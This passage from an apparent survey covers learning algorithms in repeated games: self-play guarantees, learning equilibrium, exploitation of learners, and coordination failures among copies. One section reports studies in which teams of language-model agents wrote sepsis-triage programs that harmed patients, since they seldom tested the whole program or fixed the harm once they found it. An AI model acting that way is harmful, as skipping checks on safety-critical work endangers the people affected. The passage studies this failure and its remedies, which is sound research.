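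If a player fails a test, CMLeS switches to a subroutine that models the opponent. It builds one model for each possible length of memory and compares each model with the next longer one. Suppose an opponent plays action $a$ with probability 0.2 after one move and 0.7 after another. A model with no memory makes the same prediction in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them. When the longer models stop making clearly different predictions, the subroutine chooses the shortest adequate model and learns a best response to it.

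This can greatly reduce exploration. Chakraborty and Stone tested the subroutine in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents that defected if the learner had defected in any of the last five rounds. There are 32,768 possible five-round histories and more than a billion ten-round histories. With $K_{\max}=10$, the learner identified the right memory length after about 2,000 rounds and played nearly optimally by 20,000, when PCM was still exploring at random. The comparison put PCM at a disadvantage because Chakraborty and Stone had included an opponent with a ten-round memory in its target class, so it had to explore the longer histories.

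The tested program differed slightly from the one in the proof. It treated its estimates as accurate after only 20 observations of each history, because the number the theory requires was far too high to use.

### Propose, then adapt

DiGiovanni and Zell describe most algorithms of this kind as "propose, then adapt". The algorithm first proposes something that would work well if the other player were a copy. If the other player doesn't go along, the algorithm looks for a best response, and it uses the security strategy as a last resort. All the algorithms in the table guarantee approximately the security value against everyone else.

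| Algorithm | What it proposes | Promise to copies | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaStrategy | The opponent should give in to its commitment | At least the payoff of an undominated stage-game equilibrium | Stationary players |
| Manipulator | A deal that favours itself | At least the payoff of an undominated stage-game equilibrium | Players that remember $k$ rounds |
| PCM | The plan with the highest total payoff | An efficient outcome of the repeated game | Stationary players, or players that remember $k$ rounds |
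| CMLeS | A stage-game equilibrium | Convergence to a stage-game equilibrium | Players that remember at most $K_{\max}$ rounds |

### What the trial period costs

The guarantees concern average payoffs over the whole game, so the game must be long enough to make up for losses during the trial. Powers and colleagues calculate the length needed when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Players can lose at most $\tau$ in a trial of $\tau$ rounds, and playing another $2\tau/\varepsilon$ rounds reduces the average loss to at most $\varepsilon/2$ per round. If the trial lasts 10,000 rounds and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the players need two million more rounds.

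Shorter trials may work in practice. When Powers and colleagues reduced the length of their four-player games from 200,000 rounds to 5,000, PCM's average payoff fell only from 0.272 to 0.259. But these figures cover only the last tenth of each game, so they leave out most of the payoff lost during the trial.

Signals can also lower payoffs. In Chicken, if the prearranged action in CMLeS is to dare, the copies earn nothing for most of each test. Chakraborty and Stone acknowledge that payoffs may be low during this phase and consider the problem very challenging.

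A signal can also permanently lose an opponent's cooperation. PCM's signal requires two different actions, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma a PCM player has to defect for part of it. An opponent that never forgives a defection will then defect forever, although it would have cooperated with a player that sent no signal. The 2007 criterion doesn't count this as a failure, because its benchmark is only how well the learner could have done after the trial.

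### Impostors and unrecognised copies

Anyone who knows a recognition sequence can imitate it. In repeated Prisoner's Dilemma competitions, some entrants used such sequences by submitting groups of programs that recognised each other by their first five to ten moves. These groups did very well in 2004 and 2005, and *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that designers can disguise such groups as ordinary strategies.

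An early strategy called "handshake" cooperates with players that open with the right moves and defects against all others. *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) points out that a stranger can get the same cooperation by knowing this password or matching it by chance. A player choosing at random between two actions would match a five-move password in one game out of 32 on average, and a ten-move password in one out of 1,024. If the handshake player then kept cooperating whatever its opponent did, an impostor could defect in every later round, leaving the handshake player with 0 per round, less than its security value of 1.

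How much an impostor can gain depends on what copies give each other and whether they keep checking. PCM keeps monitoring payoffs after the signal, so it will probably detect an impostor that causes a large enough loss. An impostor that follows the plan does no harm, and Powers and colleagues count it as cooperating even if it runs a different algorithm.

An opponent gains little by posing as a copy of CMLeS. In Chicken, an impostor could pass every test and dare the rest of the time until CMLeS happened to draw the equilibrium in which CMLeS yields. The impostor would then get 4 per round. But it could have got the same by daring in every round from the start, because CMLeS would have learned to yield.

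A test can also reject a genuine copy. Suppose two companies use CMLeS, but one sets $K_{\max}$ to 10 and the other to 12. In the second test, one copy changes its action after ten rounds and the other after twelve, so each classifies the other as a stranger. Each then models the other as having a short memory, although neither does. The promise for copies no longer applies, so only the safety promise still holds.

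### Opponents outside the target class

The safety guarantee is very weak in games where players could cooperate. Against an unknown player in Stag Hunt, it ensures a payoff of only about 1 per round, even if a best response would earn 5. The learner may do better in practice, as MetaStrategy and Manipulator did in the tournaments, but the theorem gives no conditions under which it will.

A larger target class helps only up to a point. Chakraborty and Stone note that any algorithm that tries to exploit one class of opponents as fully as possible can be exploited by another. In 2026, Pedersen and Crandall still described adapting to arbitrary unknown players as an unsolved challenge in games that mix cooperation and conflict.

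The first published version of CMLeS was not always safe against unfamiliar opponents, because the learner could settle on a bad model of one and earn less than its security value indefinitely. Chakraborty and Stone corrected this by having the learner regularly compare its average payoff with the security value and, if it has fallen behind, play the security strategy until it catches up.

### Promises that conflict

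However long the trial, no algorithm can guarantee both vanishing external regret against everyone and a near-best response to tit-for-tat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that response is to cooperate, which leaves an external regret of about 1 per round because defecting would have scored more against the same opponent moves. For the same reason, an algorithm with vanishing regret can't keep cooperating with a copy of itself.

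A learner's guarantees also depend on what it can observe. *Joint Action Learners in Competitive Stochastic Games* (Parashkevov, 2007) considers an opponent that always plays its part of an equilibrium. A learner that can't see the opponent's payoffs cannot be sure of finding its own part of that equilibrium, for much the same reason that uncoupled dynamics can miss the equilibrium in Matching Pennies.

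Safety also conflicts with learning equilibrium, which requires that no user can gain by switching to another algorithm while the others keep theirs. Powers and colleagues show this with Chicken. An algorithm that guarantees the security value of 1 against everyone must yield almost all the time to a player that always dares. A user whose opponent runs such an algorithm can therefore get about 4 per round by always daring. Two safe algorithms can't both earn 4 against each other, so at least one user would gain by switching to always daring. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, designed a learner that punishes signs of exploitation instead of always giving in.

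## Whether users would keep to the same algorithm

If one learning algorithm were clearly better than the rest, everyone might adopt it, and self-play would become the normal case. Each user would then have a reason to keep it only if no other algorithm earned more against it. Many well-known learning algorithms don't meet this condition, because an opponent who knows how they adapt can steer their play.

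### Learning equilibrium

Brafman and Tennenholtz argue in *Efficient learning equilibrium* (2004) that AI researchers adopted the self-play assumption from economics without its justification. Economists who model human learning can assume a common rule because people are built in much the same way. Rival designers of artificial agents may well choose different algorithms, so each choice is a move in a game against the other designers.

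A learning equilibrium is an equilibrium of that larger game. Let $U_i(M,\pi,\rho)$ be player $i$'s long-run average payoff when the stage game is $M$ and the players use the algorithms $\pi$ and $\rho$. The pair is a learning equilibrium for a class of games if, for every game $M$ in the class and all alternatives $\pi'$ and $\rho'$,

$$U_1(M,\pi',\rho)\le U_1(M,\pi,\rho)\quad\text{and}\quad U_2(M,\pi,\rho')\le U_2(M,\pi,\rho)$$

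The players may not know which game they are in, so the algorithms must be best responses to each other in every game they might be playing. The definition allows $\pi$ and $\rho$ to differ, so to justify assuming self-play, an algorithm has to be in equilibrium with a copy of itself.

Passing this test doesn't guarantee a good result, since a program that always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma passes it.

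Brafman and Tennenholtz also want the equilibrium to work quickly. In an efficient learning equilibrium, each player's average payoff is nearly as high as in some Nash equilibrium of the stage game after a number of rounds that is polynomial in the number of actions and the required accuracy. A player who deviates has gained almost nothing after a similarly bounded number of rounds. They argue that a deviation that benefits a player now and hurts it only after exponentially many rounds is hardly irrational.

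### Explore, agree, punish

Efficient learning equilibria exist for all two-player games in which both players see each other's actions and payoffs. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's construction, the players first explore together. If each has two actions, player 1 plays 1, 1, 2, 2 while player 2 plays 1, 2, 1, 2, so after four rounds they have seen every outcome. Both then use a shared rule to compute the same Nash equilibrium and play it in every later round.

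If one player departs from this script, the other tries to minimise the deviator's payoff. This is harder when the deviation happens during exploration, because the punisher doesn't yet know the game. The punisher assumes that every outcome it hasn't seen gives the deviator nothing, and plays the strategy that would hurt the deviator most if this were true. Either the punishment works or the players reach a new outcome, which corrects the punisher's model. With $k$ actions per player, there are only $k^2$ outcomes to discover. After that, the deviator averages at most about its security value, which is no more than it would get in any Nash equilibrium.

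For two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and an accuracy of 0.1, the proof allows about 512,000 rounds to discover each of the four outcomes. The algorithm would usually need far fewer.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this construction leads to mutual defection, the only equilibrium of the stage game. A variant is designed to reach the highest total payoff instead and lets the players pay each other. Copies of this variant cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and get 3 each without payments. In Chicken, one player dares in every round and pays the other 1.5, which leaves both with 2.5.

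These results depend on seeing the other player's payoffs. Suppose the row player sees only its own payoff and the other's action, and doesn't know which of these two games it is playing.

| | Game 1, left | Game 1, right | Game 2, left | Game 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

The row player's payoffs are the same in both games. The only equilibrium is Down and Right in game 1, and Up and Left in game 2. An efficient learning equilibrium would have to reach that equilibrium in each game. But in game 2, the column player can behave as it would in game 1. The row player cannot tell the difference and ends up playing Down, so the column player gets 10 instead of 9 and the row player gets 1 instead of 6. The column player therefore gains by deviating, so no efficient learning equilibrium covers both games.

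### Recovering from mistakes

The threat of punishment keeps users from switching, but it can be disastrous if an agent makes a mistake. Suppose two copies of Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm each make one wrong move in the same round of Chicken. Each detects the other's deviation and punishes it by daring forever. Both get 0, although either could get 1 by yielding.

*Robust Learning Equilibrium*, by Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, therefore defines a stricter condition. A learning equilibrium is robust if the algorithms would still be in equilibrium after any finite number of rounds in which the players deviated from them. The copies in Chicken fail this condition because, after the slip, each would gain by abandoning its algorithm.

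Ashlagi and colleagues show that robust learning equilibria exist in a practical setting, a repeated auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Bidders know what the item is worth to them but not to others. After each auction they learn only the winning bid and how many people made it. A family of simple bidding algorithms is in robust equilibrium, even if the auctioneer reports wrong results for a while. The impossibility result above does not apply because they consider a restricted class of games.

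### The objection to equilibrium among learning rules

Some game theorists, including Fudenberg and Kreps according to Shoham and colleagues, reject the whole approach. As a foundation for learning, it is circular. Economists study learning partly to explain how players could reach equilibrium, and starting with learning rules that are already in equilibrium leaves unexplained how the players found those rules.

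Shoham and colleagues reply that equilibrium among learning rules is a legitimate normative theory. Designers can use it to identify which sets of algorithms would be stable, whether or not it explains how anyone arrived at them. They add that its practical value depends on how complex the stage game is and how long play lasts.

This answers the charge of circularity, but stability alone is not enough to defend self-play, because the defence also depends on users all arriving at the same algorithm. Brafman and Tennenholtz's construction works with any Nash equilibrium of the stage game, so there are many stable choices. They suggest that a mediator with no stake in the game could recommend one. Without such coordination, two users could each choose a sound algorithm and still end up with different ones.

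### Teaching a learner

Shoham and colleagues use the following game to show that learning cannot be separated from teaching.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

In any one round, Down is better than Up for the row player whatever the column player does. But against a column player who learns, the row player does better in the long run by always playing Up. If the row player always plays Down, the column player will settle on Left, and the row player gets 2 and the column player gets 1. If the row player always plays Up, the column player will learn to play Right, and they get 3 and 2 respectively.

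Suppose two copies of fictitious play have spent 100 rounds at Down and Left. The row player's user then switches to a program that always plays Up. The column player prefers Right once more than a third of the row player's past moves are Up, which takes about 50 rounds. The row player loses 1 in each of these rounds and gains 1 in every later round, so the gains offset the losses about 100 rounds after the switch. Fictitious play is therefore not in equilibrium with its copy.

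Here the column player gains too, but the row player can get more by playing Up just over a third of the time and Down otherwise. Right is still the column player's best response, so the row player averages almost 3.67 and the column player about 0.67. This is the column player's security value and is less than the 1 it got before the switch.

The Stackelberg value is the payoff that the best commitment strategy, such as MetaStrategy's, earns against a best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that under mild conditions a player who knows the game can earn at least about this value against any no-regret learner. If the learner has only two actions, as in the game above, the player can earn no more than this.

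With three or more actions, many common learners are more vulnerable. Multiplicative weights, for example, almost never plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best. Deng and colleagues call such algorithms mean-based. An opponent can let one action build up a lead and then change its own behaviour, and the learner will respond only when that lead is gone. In some games this earns the opponent more than the Stackelberg value.

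Low swap regret, a stricter condition on the learner, prevents this. An algorithm meets it if it could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another. Nobody can get more than about the Stackelberg value against such a learner, but that value can still be high enough to justify switching algorithms. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) showed in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* that when both players have low swap regret, one of them can often gain substantially by abandoning its algorithm. This is true of almost every game without a pure equilibrium, although zero-sum games such as Matching Pennies are exceptions.

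*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) studies a learner who commits to an algorithm, which an opponent with unknown payoffs then exploits as well as possible. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other does at least as well against every such opponent and clearly better against some. Multiplicative weights is not Pareto-optimal, but every algorithm with low swap regret is. This is a reason to prefer low swap regret against strategic opponents whose payoffs are unknown. However, Brown and colleagues show that it doesn't guarantee that an algorithm is in equilibrium with a copy of itself.

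Liu and colleagues' RP-Regret measure comes closer to the test because it accounts for opponents' reactions, but it compares strategies against a fixed sequence of opponents' strategies. A user who switches algorithms may also change how opponents revise their strategies, and a teacher exploits this.

### Foolproof Cooperative Learning

An algorithm can discourage switching by not learning the behavior that a selfish opponent tries to train into it. *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) presents such an algorithm for symmetric games, in which no player has a built-in advantage, including games whose state changes with the players' actions. The players don't know the game at first, but they see everyone's actions and rewards.

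The learner keeps three kinds of value estimate:

- what the whole group can earn if everyone cooperates;
- what each player could earn by defecting while the others cooperate;
- what each player could still earn if the others all punished it.

The learner uses the cooperative estimate to work out the joint plan with the highest total payoff, and the players rotate through its roles. In Chicken, they take turns daring. In a symmetric game, the rotation gives the egalitarian solution.

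The estimates also determine how long a punishment must last. If player $j$ gets $V^c_j$ by cooperating, $V^d_j$ by defecting and $V^r_j$ while the others punish it, the number of punishment rounds is

$$K_j=\left\lceil\frac{V^d_j-V^c_j}{V^c_j-V^r_j}\right\rceil$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma these values are 3, 4 and 1, so $K_j$ is 1/2, rounded up to 1. A player who defects once and then suffers one round of punishment gets 4 + 1 = 5, compared with 6 for cooperating twice. Because the punishment ends, a selfish learner that tries defection can discover that cooperation yields more, which Brafman and Tennenholtz's punisher never gives it the chance to do.

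A player who explores by trying a random action looks like a defector. Jacq and colleagues solve this problem by having all copies of the algorithm explore at the same prearranged times, when no copy counts an unusual move as a defection. They prove that the algorithm with this shared schedule is a learning equilibrium for repeated symmetric games. In their experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, two selfish learners eventually did worse against the algorithm than a copy of it did.

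The proof requires the players to communicate about exploration and assumes that no group of them defects together. Two users who installed the program separately, with different schedules, would mistake each other's exploration for defection. So the theorem shows that a team has no reason to break an agreement it has already made.

### LAFF

DiGiovanni and Tewari wanted an algorithm that could also deal with opponents using a different one. Theirs, LAFF ("Lead and Follow Fairly"), is for two players who know the payoffs and can condition their actions on a public random signal, such as a coin toss. It has a different aim for each of three classes of opponent.

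| Opponent | What LAFF aims for |
|---|---|
| Bounded memory: follows a fixed rule based on the last $K$ rounds | The payoff of a best response |
| Follower: learns a best response once LAFF's behaviour settles | The best deal the follower will accept |
| Adversarial: may do anything | The security value |

Some followers accept any deal that LAFF can enforce, and others insist on the egalitarian solution. The theorem covers only these two extremes.

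LAFF switches between four sub-algorithms. One learns a best response, another proposes the deal most favourable to LAFF, another proposes the egalitarian solution, and the last plays the security strategy. LAFF starts with the most ambitious and moves to the next when its average payoff falls too far short of the target. It returns to the best-response learner between the others because some opponents with a short memory allow only an intermediate payoff.

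So far this resembles Manipulator, but LAFF also has a fairness threshold, which its user might set to its payoff under the egalitarian solution. If the best response to an opponent seems to earn less than the threshold, LAFF instead plays its part of the egalitarian solution and punishes departures from it if needed to make them unprofitable.

Suppose an opponent always dares in Chicken. With a threshold of 2.5, LAFF does not accept the 1 it could get by yielding. It eventually follows the coin to determine which of them should dare, even though the opponent always does. Half the time both dare and get nothing, and half the time LAFF yields. The opponent averages 2, less than the 2.5 it could have had by taking turns. LAFF averages 0.5, below its security value.

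Non-exploitability can therefore lower LAFF's own payoff. DiGiovanni and Tewari exclude opponents like this one from the classes for which they promise LAFF a good payoff. They prove instead that such opponents cannot average more than the egalitarian solution would have given them, provided that solution is enforceable and the game is long enough for LAFF to recognise the exploitation.

For the opponents it does cover, LAFF's regret against the relevant target is, with high probability, at most of order

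$$\big(SA\log(T/\delta)\big)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

up to further logarithmic factors. Here $A$ is the number of LAFF's actions, and $S$ is the number of situations that players with a memory of $K$ rounds can distinguish. At this rate, halving the shortfall per round takes about eight times as many rounds. $S$ also grows quickly, because the players remember the public signals as well as the actions. With two actions each and a memory of five rounds, it is about 4.2 million.

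DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF and seven other algorithms in 11 games of 200,000 rounds. The table shows average payoffs for three of the algorithms, with the row player's first. Bully always insists on the deal that is best for itself.

| | Bully | Q-learning | LAFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bully** | 0.48, 0.44 | 0.91, 0.63 | 0.61, 0.49 |
| **Q-learning** | 0.68, 0.85 | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.71, 0.84 |
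| **LAFF** | 0.55, 0.61 | 0.90, 0.66 | 0.77, 0.74 |

Copies of Q-learning do well together, but either user would gain by switching to Bully. Unlike Q-learning, LAFF is the best response to itself among the eight algorithms, though the next best earned only 0.01 or 0.02 less against it. An algorithm outside these eight might do better.

Bully paired with Q-learning is an equilibrium too. Each user would prefer to have Bully, but if both choose it, they get the lowest payoffs in the table. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that users could agree on LAFF more easily because nobody has to accept the weaker position. In their simulated population, where successful algorithms spread, LAFF took over completely on average. They measured success by an algorithm's payoff on its worse side of the game, reasoning that users don't know in advance which side they will be on, and this penalises algorithms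 that do well on only one side.

### When fair players disagree

Punishment deters deviations only if both players agree on what counts as one. Even two users of the same egalitarian program can disagree, because the egalitarian solution depends on the units of payoff. If two users are playing Chicken and each enters the other's payoffs in a unit that makes them look twice as large, each program calculates that its own user should dare in two thirds of the rounds. Both players then dare at once in at least a third of the rounds, and each program counts the other's play as a deviation from the fair agreement. If both punish by daring, and both count the other's punishment as a new deviation, they get nothing for the rest of the game, which is less than two selfish learners could have got.

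Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, argue that users have to coordinate on a welfare function, a measure of how good an outcome is for the players together. Their algorithm, L-TFT ("learning tit-for-tat"), learns the policy that maximises this function and punishes an opponent that seems to be learning something else. It runs a statistical test of whether a cooperative learner that sometimes explores could plausibly have made the opponent's moves, so it doesn't need a shared exploration schedule.

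The test can make mistakes, so Clifton and Riché add a rule to prevent feuds. A player announces when it is punishing, and a player being punished doesn't punish back. In experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game, copies of the algorithm learned to cooperate. An opponent designed to defect only when the test would miss the defection also ended up cooperating.

This rule stops a single false alarm from turning into endless retaliation, but it relies on honest announcements. It also wouldn't settle a real disagreement about fairness, because the players would return to their incompatible plans when the punishment ended, and the next test would fail too. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge a similar weakness in LAFF, whose fixed threshold may prevent it from cooperating with algorithms that follow another reasonable standard of fairness.

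### Whether selfish learning survives competition

Users might also reach a common algorithm gradually, by copying whatever has worked for others. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated this process with two learning rules. Under both, a player repeatedly considers a small random change to their strategy. A selfish learner accepts the change if it raises their own payoff. A player using the other rule, fairness-mediated team learning, usually accepts changes that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when it is large.

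In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2. Only about 6 per cent of pairs of selfish learners ended up cooperating with each other, and most ended up defecting. When one of the two was a team learner, most pairs cooperated. The team learner begins by cooperating occasionally, although this lowers its own payoff. It then moves towards strategies that reward the other player's cooperation, until cooperating is the selfish learner's best response. The team learner is again teaching the other player, but it aims for an equal share.

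McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete, with more successful rules becoming more common. The outcome depended on how long the players had to learn before the rules were compared. With fewer than about 20 opportunities to change strategy, selfish learning won. With more than about 60, team learning took over even if only one player in a thousand used it at first. Between those numbers, either rule could win if enough players used it at the start. So a user who expects a long relationship can gain by abandoning selfish learning even if everyone else keeps it.

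Selfish learning can survive in games where taking turns gives the highest total payoff and selfish learners already reach an efficient outcome. Chicken, with the payoffs used here, is one such game. Two selfish learners often end up with one always daring and the other always yielding, which gives the same total payoff as taking turns. In the model, a rule's success depends on its average payoff across both roles, so the unequal split doesn't make selfish learning less successful.

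The evolutionary model included only two rules, selfish learning and team learning. It shows that selfish learning can be displaced, but not that team learning would survive competition with a program like Bully, which doesn't learn. Both rules compare strategies by how they would do against the opponent's current strategy. A player who sees only the opponent's moves would have to estimate that strategy.

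## Whether deploying many copies in an unknown setting is justified

Users' reasons for keeping to a shared algorithm matter less if one company or public body deploys most of the players itself. Such a deployer may know neither the game nor the other players, but might still argue for deploying many copies of one learner from four premises:

1. The learner does well with copies of itself.
2. The other players it meets will be copies.
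3. The game is one that the theorem about copies covers.
4. What is good for the copies is what the deployer wants, and what other people affected by the game want.

A proof about self-play supports only the premise that the learner does well with copies of itself, as measured by the proof's benchmark. Copies of AWESOME, for example, satisfy its self-play theorem by defecting forever in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The other premises are about the setting, so the deployer needs separate evidence for them.

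### Errors that copies share

A result about two copies doesn't settle how a hundred will do, partly because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of $n$ copies makes an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two copies have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\big[n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\rho\sigma^2$$

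As $n$ grows, the variance of the average tends to $\rho\sigma^2$ instead of zero. If each copy's forecast of demand has a standard error of 10 units, the average of 100 independent forecasts has a standard error of 1. If the forecast errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the standard error is about 5.5, and adding more copies barely reduces it. Deterministic copies that see the same data have a correlation of 1, so averaging their forecasts doesn't reduce the error at all.

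Correlation changes how many copies fail at once, but not how many failures to expect. If each of 100 copies fails in 1 per cent of situations, there is one failure per situation on average. If the failures are independent, six or more copies fail together in only about one situation in 2,000, whereas identical copies all fail together in one situation in 100. Identical copies are therefore worse wherever simultaneous failures do more damage than the same number spread out over time.

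Copies can also interfere with each other even when none of them is mistaken about the facts. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents running the same language model one job each to complete on either of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round, and server B could process two. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna agents saw a shared report of the previous round's traffic, all 16 chose A in the first round. A rejected ten of the jobs, and those ten agents all switched to B. The eight still waiting then all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. The groups finished their jobs sooner without the traffic report.

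In another test, server A had broken down and recovered, and the nine agents that still had jobs learned that one request to A had succeeded. The agents, which ran Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, knew that a recovery would last, and all nine chose A. The servers completed six jobs when they could have completed eight. Each agent had a two-thirds chance of success at A, but would have been certain to succeed if it alone had switched to B. If each had independently chosen A with probability 3/4, the servers would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

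Ezaki and colleagues reduced the crowding by giving the agents numbers without telling them what the numbers were for. Agents running GPT-6.1 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed more jobs when the numbers within a group differed than when they were all the same. Overall, the agents chose each server about as often in both cases, so the groups improved because their members' choices became less correlated, much as independent random draws let copies take turns in Chicken.

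### Teams of language-model agents

The convergence and regret theorems apply to precisely specified learning algorithms, so evidence about teams of language-model agents has to come from experiments. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight programmers. The nine agents were copies of the same model with different roles. The model's parameters stayed fixed, so the agents could adapt to what they read during the task but did not learn in any more lasting way.

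One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000, but no program could do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by single agents. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at 3 points. A deployer could not have predicted the result on one task from the other.

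In the sepsis task, team members were less likely than a single agent to test the complete program, to discover that it harmed patients, or to fix it after discovering the harm. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, because each agent kept to its own part of the work. The explanation fits the news task less well. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. Peer review and group chat were unreliable.

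The copies in those teams shared a goal, whereas each agent in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) worked for a different user. Each team used a single model, so it was in effect a group of copies, again with fixed parameters. In one setting, agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all the researchers' jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 64 per cent for a single Opus 5 agent acting for everyone. Teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7 per cent.

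Larger teams were less active. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. But better instructions could remove the gap between teams and a single agent in some settings. When Paliskara and colleagues had agents schedule urgent appointments at a clinic, clearer rules raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3 per cent.

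Both studies show that a model's good behaviour on its own is weak evidence of how several copies will behave together. They don't show that the agents failed because they were copies, since both compare one agent with several rather than a team of copies with a mixed team.

### When some of the other players are strangers

Suppose that a share $q$ of a copy's encounters are with other copies and the rest are with strangers. How large $q$ must be for cooperation to pay depends on the game. In Stag Hunt, if the strangers all hunt rabbits, copies that hunt stag get 5 with each other and nothing with strangers, an average of $5q$. Hunting rabbits would always give them 1, so hunting stag pays when

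$$5q>1,\quad\text{or}\quad q>\tfrac15$$

A single user would make the same calculation. As long as the other copies hunt stag, a user whose copy switched to rabbits would get 1 instead of $5q$.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the designer and the user disagree. Suppose strangers always defect, and a copy must either always cooperate or always defect. A designer who sets the rule for every copy compares $3q$ from cooperating with 1 from defecting, and prefers cooperation when $q>1/3$. But a user who switches alone gets 4 from each copy that still cooperates and 1 from each stranger, an average of

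$$4q+(1-q)=3q+1$$

This is always 1 more than the user would get by cooperating, whatever the value of $q$.

The difference comes from what each person controls. Suppose two copies both cooperate with probability $p$. Each then averages

$$3p^2+4p(1-p)+(1-p)^2=1+2p$$

A designer who raises the probability $p$ that each copy cooperates raises both payoffs. But if a user controls only their own copy's $p$, and the other copy cooperates with probability $r$, the user's average payoff is $1+3r-p$, so raising $p$ lowers it.

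Training can create the designer's position artificially. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) proved that in symmetric games, training a policy against a copy that changes along with it is equivalent to training players who share their rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, shared rewards lead to constant cooperation, which earns nothing against a stranger who always defects. Aghajohari and colleagues therefore also trained their agents against an opponent that approximates a best response to them. In a coin-collecting game, an opponent that searched for its own most profitable moves cooperated fully with these agents but exploited agents trained with an earlier method.

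Repetition also brings the designer's and the user's interests closer together, because a copy can respond to what a stranger does. Over 100 rounds, tit-for-tat gets 300 from a copy and 99 from a stranger who always defects. Copies that always defect get 100 from everyone. The designer therefore prefers tit-for-tat when $q$ is above 1/201. A user who switched to constant defection would get 103 from each tit-for-tat copy, so keeping tit-for-tat is better for the user when $q$ is above 1/198. In this example, a deployer needs only about one encounter in 200 to be with a copy. (Other strangers might exploit a learner in ways that tit-for-tat doesn't prevent.)

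A deployer who doesn't know $q$ can still compare options like these, because the average payoffs are linear in $q$ and only its expected value matters. But a guarantee that requires every player to be a copy applies less often in larger groups. If each player is a copy with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a copy in a ten-player game has only a 39 per cent chance that the other nine are all copies, so the guarantee would fail to apply in most games. Updates also reduce how often a program meets its own version. If a deployer runs 90 per cent of all the programs and has updated half of them, this happens in only about 45 per cent of encounters.

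### Agents from separate training runs

Agents trained in separate runs of the same algorithm can still fail to work together, because their strategies are fixed after training and may follow different conventions. Cross-play tests reveal this problem by pairing agents from different runs instead of agents that trained together.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each pick one of ten levers and receive a reward only if they pick the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together learn to agree on one of the nine better levers and receive 1. But those nine levers are indistinguishable, so agents from separate runs agree only one time in nine and average about 0.11. They would do better to pick the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both identify.

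The paper's method, Other-Play, finds this solution by training each agent with a partner that sees the game under different labels:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, and $\phi$ is a relabelling drawn at random from the set $\Phi$ of the game's symmetries. A convention that depends on arbitrary labels does badly under this objective. The designer must know the symmetries in advance, which may be impossible in an unfamiliar game.

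The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and use a limited number of hints to play the cards in order. The maximum score is 25. Agents from one leading method of the time averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Adding Other-Play and a second training task, predicting which cards were playable, raised the score with agents from other runs to 22.07. Hu and colleagues also tested the agents with 20 members of a board-game club, who averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with an agent from ordinary self-play.

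Other-Play agents from separate runs coordinated less well with three players than with two. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents averaged 23.98 in self-play, 17.36 with agents from other runs, and 12.18 with Clone Bot, a program that imitates people.

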